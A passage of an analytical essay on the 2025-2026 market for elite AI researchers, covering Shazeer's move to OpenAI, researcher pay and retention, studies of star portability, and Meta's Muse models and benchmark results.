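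ChatGPT appeared the following year and made Google's caution look like a mistake. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for the Character.AI licence, and both founders returned. Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026). Shazeer became a technical co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

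His contribution there is hard to establish. TMTPost repeats a Silicon Valley story that he found a deep bug in Gemini, and that fixing it made training much more efficient. It also says that more than one Google employee credited him with saving the project. Google hasn't confirmed this. Gemini improved greatly while he was there, but hundreds of other researchers also worked on it, and it had an enormous supply of Google's own chips.

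He stayed for about 22 months. Over that time, the $2.7 billion comes to nearly $1.5 billion a year, which also got Google De Freitas, about 30 other people and the licence. At a lab that spends $50 billion a year on compute, he could have justified the whole price by making that spending about 3% more productive. If the story about the bug is true, the repair could have produced that gain by itself.

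On 18 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. He called the decision difficult but gave no reason in the statement quoted in RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI*. Asianet Newsable's *Did Google’s AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?* (2026) reports that he was to oversee research on model architecture. Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it had taken ten years.

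Kahn doubts that money was the main motive, since Shazeer was already very rich, although OpenAI was preparing to go public and its stock might have made him much richer. Current and former employees told Kahn that Google DeepMind remained bureaucratic and averse to risk. Shazeer reportedly made the same complaints before he left the first time. If those problems were why he left again, Google brought him back for $2.7 billion without fixing them.

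### How much of the fall in Alphabet's shares was due to Shazeer

News outlets blamed the departures of Shazeer and John Jumper for the fall of about 5% in Alphabet's shares on Monday, 22 June. It is hard to blame Shazeer's departure alone, because the shares rose 1.17% to $368.03 on Thursday, 18 June, when investors knew about his exit but not Jumper's, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Jim Cramer Calls Noam Shazeer’s Jump to OpenAI a ‘Coup’*. The wider market also rose that day, which could have hidden a small negative effect, but investors had a full trading session to react and did not sell heavily.

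Jumper announced his move to Anthropic on Friday, a US market holiday, so investors could not trade on the news until Monday. Semafor reports that technology shares also fell generally and that SpaceX was in the middle of a steep decline. Alphabet owned about 5% of SpaceX, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline*. By Monday, a California court had also refused Google a new trial in a case about whether YouTube is addictive for young people, and Barchart lists the ruling among the pressures on Alphabet's shares.

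Economists usually separate a company's own news from the market's movement by calculating an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market. Suppose β is 1.1 and the market fell 1% on Monday. The market then accounts for 1.1 percentage points of Alphabet's fall, leaving 3.9. Even if SpaceX had lost $400 billion in value, Alphabet's stake would have lost only $20 billion, or about 0.4% of Alphabet's own value. That would leave about 3.5 points for the two departures, the court case and everything else specific to the company.

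These inputs are illustrative, but a substantial unexplained fall fits the evidence. Alphabet did worse that day than the Nasdaq index and other large technology companies, according to Thairath's *Google Parent Alphabet Shares Plunge Most in a Year* (2026). The departures probably account for a good part of the difference. If they explained all 3.5 points and Shazeer was responsible for half, his exit would have cost shareholders almost $80 billion, nearly 30 times what Google paid for the Character.AI deal. It is very unlikely that investors valued one researcher's work that highly.

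A better explanation is that the first resignation could have been a personal choice, but a second within days suggested that Google was losing its appeal to leading researchers. The analyst Gil Luria made a similar point to Quartz, saying that the exits raised concern that Google was losing the competition for talent. Later news also fits this explanation, as Alphabet's shares gave up their gains on 25 June after reports that more researchers planned to leave, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Hit By Another Wave Of AI Departures* (2026).

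The shares then rose about 5% on 29 June, when Alphabet joined the Dow Jones Industrial Average and tension between the United States and Iran eased. They were still 4% below their level on the day Shazeer announced his move, at $353.56. In July they fell 7% in one day after Alphabet raised its spending plans. The wider market was also falling, which Peers, in *Wall Street Sends Google a Message*, attributes partly to war and oil prices. On this evidence, Shazeer's departure alone had little visible effect on the price, and the larger effect came from what several departures together implied about Google.

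### How rivals responded

OpenAI responded to Meta's offers within weeks. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay, according to the DeepLearning.AI article of 2025. The company had granted $4.4 billion in stock the year before, more than its revenue. By the end of 2025 it had also given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and shortened the vesting schedule for new employees, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in DeepLearning.AI's review of the year.

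Kahn reports that Google began giving some DeepMind researchers stock options that vest faster than usual. Faster vesting makes a job more attractive, but it leaves employees with less to lose if they quit. Shazeer and Jumper both left, though Kahn thinks they probably had these options. With slow vesting, a rich competitor can still lure researchers by compensating them for the stock they forfeit.

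智能涌现 reports that nearly 70 core technical staff left Seed, the AI research division of China's ByteDance, during 2025. Late that year the company increased its spending on bonuses by 35% and on pay rises by 150%, and raised the salary ceiling at every grade. It also gives employees in its AI businesses "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot. The company now states a price for them and offers to buy them back, so employees can turn them into cash without waiting for a stock-market listing.

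An employee told 智能涌现 that Seed also keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. This is expensive, but unlike a retention bonus, it protects the company even if researchers leave. It also suggests that ByteDance thinks it can replace even very good researchers if it prepares for their departure.

Some companies are trying to weaken their rivals. A person at one large Chinese company told 智能涌现 that the company had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and was approaching each of them. It encouraged those who would not join to found start-ups instead, and offered to help them find investors. This is only one anonymous account, but a company that only wanted to hire these people would have little reason to help them found start-ups.

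### Pay in China in 2026

Pay for AI specialists was rising long before Meta's campaign. DeepLearning.AI's review cites an estimate that DeepMind's staff costs were about $345,000 per employee in 2014. Top pay had reached about $500,000 by 2017, and packages for leading software engineers exceeded $700,000 around 2023. These figures cover different groups, but even the highest is less than a hundredth of the yearly value of the largest packages reported in 2025.

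The Chinese figures for 2026 are useful because they cover ordinary researchers as well as stars. They come from recruiters and employees who spoke to 智能涌现, so they are approximate. The dollar amounts below assume seven yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top researchers | Over 100 million a year | Over $14 million | A few at each company |
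| Well-known senior researchers | Over 10 million a year | Over $1.4 million | 10–20 at each large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million or more a year | $700,000 or more | Dozens at each company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2–3 million a year | $290,000–430,000 | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns on core projects | 5,000–6,000 a day | $710–860 | Not stated |

The most striking increases are at the bottom of the pay scale. Two years earlier, doctoral interns earned an average of about 10,000 yuan a month, and the best-paid interns now earn that in two days. Ordinary researchers expected at least 2 million yuan a year in 2026, up from 1 million in 2025. Packages are not all cash. One doctoral graduate said a 6 million yuan offer from ByteDance included company stock options, Doubao shares and a bonus.

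Employers compete on more than the size of their pay offers. Tencent has put researchers from Silicon Valley in charge of whole teams, and recruiters tell candidates that they could run a company's AI effort in China instead of being one of several hundred researchers at OpenAI. One start-up won over a doctoral student by offering a university post in Shanghai. Another company pays recruits three months' salary if they start within a week and two months' if they start within two, but nothing after three weeks, which leaves them little time to collect other offers.

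Chinese and American pay now look similar in the middle but not at the top. An ordinary model researcher in China earns about as much as Meta's median research scientist did in 2025. Pay for the top group in China starts at $14 million a year, about 40 times what an ordinary researcher there earns. Deitke's reported package was worth $62.5 million a year, more than 150 times Meta's median. As with chief executives, employers' budgets probably explain more of this difference than researchers' abilities do.

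## What a hired researcher brings along, and who stays

A lab bases its offer on what a researcher achieved elsewhere. How much of that performance the lab gets depends on portability, the share that carries over to a new employer. General skill, such as mathematical ability or a feel for which experiments are worth running, moves with the person. Knowledge of particular methods moves too, but it is less useful at a lab with different equipment, and it goes out of date. Whatever depended on colleagues, tools and culture mostly stays behind. A researcher who worked fast because a colleague always fixed the cluster overnight when it failed will be slower at a lab where nobody does that.

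### Star analysts who changed banks

The best-known measurements of portability come from Wall Street. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if they appeared on *Institutional Investor* magazine's yearly list of top analysts, which is based on ratings by professional investors. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list in 1996.

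When star Wall Street analysts changed banks, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered even five years later. Such moves ought to be easy, because most analysts who change banks stay in the New York area, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. Of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

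Much depended on where they went:

| Type of move | Share of movers | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often did not fall, but did not improve either |

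Analysts who brought junior analysts, salespeople or traders with them did better than those who moved alone. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a more technical paper on the same question, finds no significant decline in performance, in the short or long run, for people who moved with team members. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank described spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have got in less than an hour.

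Some of the average drop may be due to luck. Analysts probably attract offers after unusually good years, and their next year would often have been worse even if they had stayed. But this should also affect analysts who moved to a bigger bank or brought a team, and they showed no clear decline. It's also possible that only the strongest analysts can persuade a team to follow them, in which case bringing a team helps less than it appears to.

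A 20% drop in output after a move can remove most of the advantage the buyer is paying for. If a star produces 1.5 times as much as the best person already at the lab, the drop reduces that to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much, so the advantage shrinks from 50% to 20%. A star who produces 22 times as much would still produce 17.6 times as much. Portability therefore matters most when the leading researchers are fairly close in ability.

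Many of the stars didn't stay long either. About 36% left the bank that had hired them within three years, and another 29% left in the following two. The more jobs an analyst had held, the more likely they were to leave again. Investors seem to have expected disappointment, because a bank's shares fell by 0.74% on average when it announced hiring a star.

In 1987, Prudential Securities tried to buy its way into the top group of investment banks. In five months it hired 12 star analysts and 30 senior bankers, offering the highest pay on Wall Street without tying it to performance. It soon ran up losses. By 1988 it had stopped recruiting analysts and dismissed a quarter of the stars.

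### How far AI researchers resemble analysts

Groysberg and colleagues warn against generalising too far from one occupation. They say they noticed the same pattern among researchers and software developers, but they measured it only in analysts.

AI researchers probably depend on their employer at least as much as analysts do. They need training code, a working cluster, prepared data and the engineers who maintain them. Google trains its models largely on its own chips with its own software, so someone who moves from there to a lab that uses Nvidia chips has a lot to relearn. This suggests that changing employers hurts AI researchers' performance more than it hurts analysts'.

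On the other hand, clients rated the analysts partly on service and accessibility, which a good sales team can improve, while a sales team has no effect on whether a training method saves compute. Many AI researchers also move to labs with more resources, and the increase is greatest when a professor joins a frontier lab. Among analysts, moves to better-resourced firms often caused no drop.

The biggest difference from analysts is that an AI researcher may know something the new employer doesn't. Analysts work mainly with information that rival banks can also get, while an AI researcher may have spent two years learning, at another employer's expense, how to train a frontier model. The early biotechnology industry is a closer comparison here.

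### Star scientists in biotechnology

*Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) describes research on 327 scientists who by 1990 had reported more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries. Where and when these scientists were publishing did much to determine where and when US biotechnology firms appeared.

In California, firms close to universities with many active star scientists seemed to do better, but the whole advantage came from firms whose scientists had written papers with those stars. According to Zucker and Darby, five such papers were associated, for an average firm, with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees. Of the ten new US biotechnology firms that investors valued most highly, nine had published with a star by 1985.

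Zucker and Darby's explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has fully written down and that others learn mainly by working with the people who have it. While a technique is new, only its discoverers and their collaborators can use it well, so they can charge a high price for their help. Later, any reputable graduate programme teaches the technique, and knowing it earns only an ordinary return.

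These results don't prove that the stars caused the success. Eminent scientists are easier to attract for promising firms, and they had good reason to choose such firms. Many also kept their university posts, so the data are better evidence about working with a star than about hiring one away.

Even so, the biotechnology and Wall Street evidence is compatible, because a star can perform worse after a move and still teach the new employer something it could not have learned as quickly any other way. Which effect matters more depends on what the employer already knows. A lab that is behind has more to learn from a recruit than a lab at the frontier.

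### What travels between AI labs

An AI researcher's most portable knowledge is the training recipe, including what failed. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to fix an unstable training run, only one of them works, and each test costs $5 million. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 attempts on average. If a recruit remembers that eight of them failed elsewhere, only two are left to test, which takes 1.5 attempts on average and saves $20 million. The saving is smaller if some of the eight failed for reasons specific to the old lab.

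This kind of knowledge helps a hiring lab catch up because it saves the lab from repeating experiments that another lab has already run. It can't take the hiring lab past the frontier, except when two labs have different pieces of a solution and one person brings them together.

It also goes stale quickly. Suppose a recruit brings methods that halve the compute needed for a given result, and the buyer's own methods are improving at the same rate as the field's. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the time the recruit saves is

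years saved = ln 2 / ln r

The *International AI Safety Report* puts r between two and six, which implies a saving of five months to a year. After that, the buyer would probably have found equivalent methods without the recruit. Delaying the recruit's start uses up some of this time, which helps explain why some employers rely on non-compete agreements. Fortune (2025) mentions strict non-competes among the methods Anthropic's rivals were using to keep researchers. A one-year ban could last until most of what a leaver knows has lost its value. In California, where such bans aren't enforceable, labs have to rely on trade-secret law, which forbids leavers to take files or pass on confidential methods, but they still know which experiments failed.

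The buyer can't keep the knowledge to itself for long either. If 20 people know a secret and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only half of those who leave join a competitor, there is still a 64% chance that the secret reaches one within a year and an 87% chance within two. So a lab that pays for a rival's methods may soon lose its own the same way. This spread of methods saves the field a lot of duplicated work.

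### Who stays after an acqui-hire

Buying a start-up's whole team should avoid some of the losses that analysts suffered when they moved alone, but only for as long as the team stays together. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US census records to study 3,700 high-tech start-ups that larger companies bought between 1990 and 2011. The sample contained 230,000 workers from these start-ups and 1.6 million ordinary hires who joined the same buyers in the same year. Kim matched workers across the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

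In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed over time, and Kim's estimates of it range from 8 to 22 percentage points. *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) also found much higher turnover among acquired workers, using different data from more than 30 million résumés.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, while most acquired workers have no say in who buys their company. Some end up somewhere slower and more bureaucratic than they wanted. To test this, Kim looked at where each company's former employees had gone. Kim counted a start-up and its buyer as mismatched if people leaving the start-up had been more likely to join other young companies than people leaving the buyer were. Mismatch raised departures among acquired workers but not among ordinary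 hires. High earners were especially likely to leave, which is a problem for a company that bought the start-up to get the best people.

The records don't show who resigned and who was dismissed. Kim excluded the roughly 10% of acquired workers who barely worked for the buyer, and found that leavers in the two groups were about equally likely to end up unemployed. Mass dismissals therefore probably don't explain the gap. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, adds that the gap was smaller for people who had worked at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders remained and for start-ups the buyer kept as separate units.

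The 34% figure is probably too high for the recent AI deals. In a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer picks the people it wants and each of them accepts an offer, so they have a choice that the workers in Kim's study lacked. But the finding about founders suggests that Shazeer's exit from Google could lead some of the Character.AI staff who came with him to leave too.

### Retention at the AI labs

The most widely quoted retention figures for AI labs come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figures show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The last column converts this into a yearly rate, assuming people left at a steady pace.

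| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These figures predate Meta's hiring campaign of summer 2025. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) has no newer retention figures for individual labs, but it reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies. Anthropic's attrition was similar, and OpenAI's was about twice as high. The comparison is slightly unfair to the labs, since new recruits tend to be more likely to leave than long-serving staff.

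SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. The firm expected some of this imbalance, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, experienced workforce to recruit from.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one it lost. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% took what they knew to a direct competitor.

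The ratio of hires to departures is easy to misread because faster growth raises it. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, but one grows by 150% and the other by 20%, their ratios are 16 to 1 and 3 to 1. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by an average of 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. With their 2025 ratios of 22 and 5.7, those growth rates imply that Anthropic lost roughly 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. This estimate combines average growth since 2022 with ratios from 2025 alone, but it suggests that growth explains only part of Anthropic's higher ratio.

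Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models, because specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But the number of these specialists probably grew, even though their share of the staff may have shrunk. If DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, 100 departures would include about 19 specialists and the 200 arrivals would include about 31.

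### Why researchers move

Researchers usually have several reasons for moving, and the public ones may not be the most important. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan about two financial attractions: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also described low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

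Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Big Technology Podcast in 2025 that he would not match Meta's largest offers. According to OODA Loop, he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. The policy also makes commercial sense, since matching every offer would encourage staff to seek them. Groysberg's research on star analysts suggests another problem with competing on pay, because those who started changing banks tended to keep moving to the highest bidder.

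Anthropic kept most of its staff anyway. The sense of mission that Ben Mann described is probably part of the reason, but employees also owned shares in a company whose value was rising very fast, and the retention figures don't show how much each mattered.

Loss of autonomy seems to have driven some people out of DeepMind. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products for Google. DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers. The embargo slows the spread of ideas to competitors through publication, but Zeki's researchers think it may have made the lab less attractive to the people who produce those ideas.

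John Jumper had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind before leaving for Anthropic in June. 机器之心's *诺奖得主出走* (2026) describes his farewell message, which thanked Demis Hassabis for trusting him to lead AlphaFold only six months after his doctorate. Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026) quotes a warm reply from Hassabis, which doesn't suggest a quarrel either. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. In the preceding year, the lab had moved most of the 29 to other projects, so it had already broken up much of the team before Jumper resigned.

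Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also joined Anthropic in 2026. He and Jumper were already famous, so they probably wanted more than a higher salary.

Jeff Dean's departure from Google in August is the clearest case of a team moving together. Dean left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments. His co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, with whom he built much of Google's early computing infrastructure, and Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who both worked on an influential early method for machine translation. 量子位's *突发，Jeff Dean离职创业！谷歌股价应声蒸发1.34万亿* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tried hard to keep them, but they preferred the fun and freedom of a start-up. Vinyals said that any fundamental change at a big company must overcome a lot of inertia.

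Google invested in the new company and became its cloud provider, so the founders kept access to Google's computers as well as their closest colleagues. Analysts who moved alone to a smaller bank had lost both kinds of support. The founders did give up a large staff and Google's internal tools, and when the company was announced they had not yet started recruiting or rented an office. Google's loss was concentrated in Gemini's leadership. Shazeer had already gone, so all three of Gemini's technical leaders had left within two months.

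Professors who leave universities for AI labs gain compute and pay, but may give up tenure, students and control over what they publish. Biotechnology gives some reason to think their research won't suffer, since Zucker and Darby found that US stars in that field published more, and more highly cited, papers while working with firms than before or after. But those scientists could often patent a discovery and then publish it. Researchers at a frontier lab that relies on secrecy have less opportunity to do so.

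Starting a company can give a researcher autonomy, compute and money at once. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

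## What Meta's hiring spree produced

Meta offers the clearest test of what a lab gains by hiring star researchers. It started from a public failure, recruited many well-known researchers within months, and has since released models that outsiders can evaluate. About a year later its models were close to the best available. But Meta also changed its chips, data, methods and management over the same period, so the recovery alone isn't enough to determine what the recruits contributed.

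### From Llama 4 to the Muse models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, critics widely panned it. Meta later admitted that it had raised its published benchmark scores by using unreleased versions of the model, each tuned for particular tasks. The public version did worse. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, quotes a former Meta executive denying a more serious charge, that the company had trained the model on the test questions.

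Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta made its deal with Scale AI and put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By the end of that month Meta had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Meta also paid over $1 billion to buy out a venture fund run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By August the unit included TBD Lab, a small team for training the largest models, alongside Meta's older research group and teams for products and infrastructure.

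Its first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, and three updates followed between July and September. On 8 September Meta launched an agent, also called Muse, that can send email and shop online for its users. Zuckerberg later said more than 10 million people had used it. Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, and a small, cheap one, Muse Ember, in November.

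### How good the models are

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of tests and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. It changed the tests several times in 2026, which lowered the scores of models that had not got worse, so only scores from the same version can be compared. The first Muse Spark scored 52 in April but 43 on the version in use by July. The strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on 2 September and 48 five days later, after another change.

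| Meta model | Date of score | Meta's score | Leading score on the same version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Muse Wonder | November | 44 | 58 | 14 |

The April release was a large jump from Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two Llama 4 models tested, which scores only 18 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). But Maverick answered without reasoning first, while Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model. Reasoning can add many points. On the index version introduced in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So a good part of Meta's 34-point gain probably came from adopting a method that OpenAI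 had demonstrated 19 months earlier.

Muse Spark was weaker at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task. Meta acknowledged gaps there and in coding, and the later versions improved most in agentic work. One test in the index compares models' work on realistic office tasks and gives them ratings like those in chess. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the first version a rating of 1,144, and by September Muse Spark 1.3 had reached 1,709. Under the usual formula, a 565-point lead means the newer model would win about 96% of comparisons with the older one.

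The best evidence that Meta was gaining on the leaders comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), which compares several months of models on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader in July, scores 62, and Meta's newest model at the time scores 53. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61. Meta therefore gained eight points while the top score rose by four. Muse Spark 1.3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released about eight weeks earlier, so on this measure Meta was roughly two months behind OpenAI. By 7 September, however, the index also included OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored five points higher than Meta's best.

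Muse Wonder Full seemed to close most of the remaining gap. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports a launch score of 56, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, on which Meta's position looked much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. Artificial Analysis had already tested Muse Wonder Full, so the ranking implies it scored at most 50, at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and at least seven behind GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder a score of 44.

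There are two plausible reasons for the fall. The new version has harder tests of coding and scientific research, where Meta may be weaker. It also bases 60% of the score on tests with private questions or answers, up from 45%, which makes it harder for a lab to prepare its models. Muse Wonder Full came first on only one of the nine tests, which covers reasoning about long documents and isn't among the private ones. The scores aren't enough to tell whether Meta trained for the benchmarks, a natural suspicion after Llama 4. The best model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI fell back in the same way, from three points behind the leader to 12.

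### SemiAnalysis's view of the first release

Artificial Analysis greeted Muse Spark as Meta's return to the AI race, but Kan and colleagues argued that it could count as a relative regression. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models had been the best open models when they came out, whereas Muse Spark trailed two open Chinese models released around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Muse Spark also wasn't open, so nobody outside Meta could download and run it.

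This criticism of what Meta had got for its money by April is fair, because Chinese labs with much less compute were giving away models that were at least as good. But it compares Muse Spark with Meta's best period. The hiring was a response to Llama 4, and Meta had improved a great deal since that model.

Kan and colleagues cared more about the rate of progress, "the slope, not the intercept". They tried Muse Spark 1.1 before its release in July and found it about as good for general agentic work as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that had been ahead of Meta in April. They didn't plan to move any of their own work to Muse Spark. Even on an optimistic view, they didn't expect Meta to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026, though they thought it might well overtake Google by then. On the newest version of the index, Muse Wonder is six points behind Gemini 4 Argon.

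### What else Meta bought

Meta planned capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, largely on data centres and the chips inside them. If, hypothetically, it had 50 star recruits who cost an average of $25 million a year each, the total would be $1.25 billion, or 1% of the midpoint of that plan. Scale AI and the venture fund add about $15 billion, but Meta paid that once, and most of it bought a large stake in a data business. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts the longer plan at over $600 billion in the United States across three years.

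Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Meta will use much of it to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, but they estimated that its training compute alone would be comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta was building five sites of at least one gigawatt each. It trained Muse Wonder at one of them, Prometheus, a network of 27 data centres on six campuses in Ohio.

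Meta itself gives much of the credit for Muse Wonder to scale. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks the company's researchers had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks they had not. When the two models performed equally well on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others. The researchers attribute this to a larger and stronger base model, the model that pretraining produces. A larger base model takes more compute to train, though good researchers may also have made this one stronger for its size.

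The data effort was also very large. To teach a model office work or programming by reinforcement learning, a lab needs thousands of practice tasks. Each task has a problem, a simulated setting, tools, and a way to check whether the model succeeded. The model learns nothing from tasks that are too easy or so hard that it never earns a reward. Mechanize, a start-up that sells such tasks, pays its software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects about one good task a week from each.

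Kan and colleagues report that in May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full-time, including 70% of its new graduates. At $400,000 each, they would cost $1.2 billion a year, about as much as the 50 hypothetical stars. They would work roughly 1.6 million hours a quarter, compared with the 2.5 million hours of expert work that Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such data, logged in the second quarter of 2026.

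Meta also began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to get realistic examples of office work. After staff objected, the company strengthened its privacy protections and let people pause the recording for half an hour. Weiss reports that some employees found the data work mind-numbing. Kan and colleagues think that view underrates the work, because it is difficult to engineer a task that a current model can't easily solve or cheat on.

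None of these methods was new. Kan and colleagues say Anthropic's engineers had been writing their own coding tasks for more than a year. DeepSeek had published its method for building a reasoning model well before Meta's hiring began.

Kahn reports Meta's claim that its new methods matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. That gain took about a year, and Epoch AI's best guess for the whole field's yearly progress is about as large, so it may not be a breakthrough. Even if Meta did improve faster than average, a lab that starts with a poor model should do so for a while, since it can adopt several years of other people's improvements at once.

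### How much the recruits contributed

The effect of the hiring spree is the difference between the models Meta released and the ones it would have released with the same chips and data effort but its old research staff, which nobody can observe. The credit can't be divided neatly either, because better methods and more chips multiply each other. Suppose the new researchers' methods get three times as much out of each chip, and Meta also uses four times as many chips. Effective compute then rises 12-fold. It would have risen only fourfold without the methods, so they appear to account for two-thirds of the total. But the extra chips appear to account for three-quarters, since compute would have risen only threefold without them, and the two shares add up to more than 100%.

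The first Muse Spark came out before Meta assigned the 3,000 engineers, so their work can't explain the jump in April. By then the new team had spent about nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods. Muse Spark 1.1 came out only about six weeks after the announcement, too soon for the engineers' tasks to have contributed much to its gains in agentic work, even though such tasks teach that kind of skill.

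Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it made Llama 4, so a lack of compute is a poor explanation for the model's failure. Something else had to change, and the obvious candidate is Meta's knowledge of how to train a reasoning model. Its recruits had plenty of that knowledge. They included Jason Wei, who had led Google's 2022 study of step-by-step answers and later worked on reasoning at OpenAI.

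But this only makes it likely that Meta needed people with up-to-date knowledge, not that it needed the most famous ones or had to pay them tens of millions of dollars a year. A larger number of good researchers on ordinary pay might have done nearly as well with a published recipe, as long as Meta gave them the same authority and compute. Wang's team could report directly to Zuckerberg and discard old methods, but Meta could have achieved some of the same benefit by reorganising without any star hires.

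The closest thing to a control group is other labs that were behind the leaders at the same time. In July 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and was three points behind Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In September Muse Spark 1.3 was one point ahead of GLM-5.3 and level with Grok 4.6. Comparing the gaps within each version of the index gives

Meta's extra gain on Z.ai = (61 − 60) − (51 − 51) = 1 point

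Meta's extra gain on SpaceXAI = (61 − 61) − (51 − 54) = 3 points

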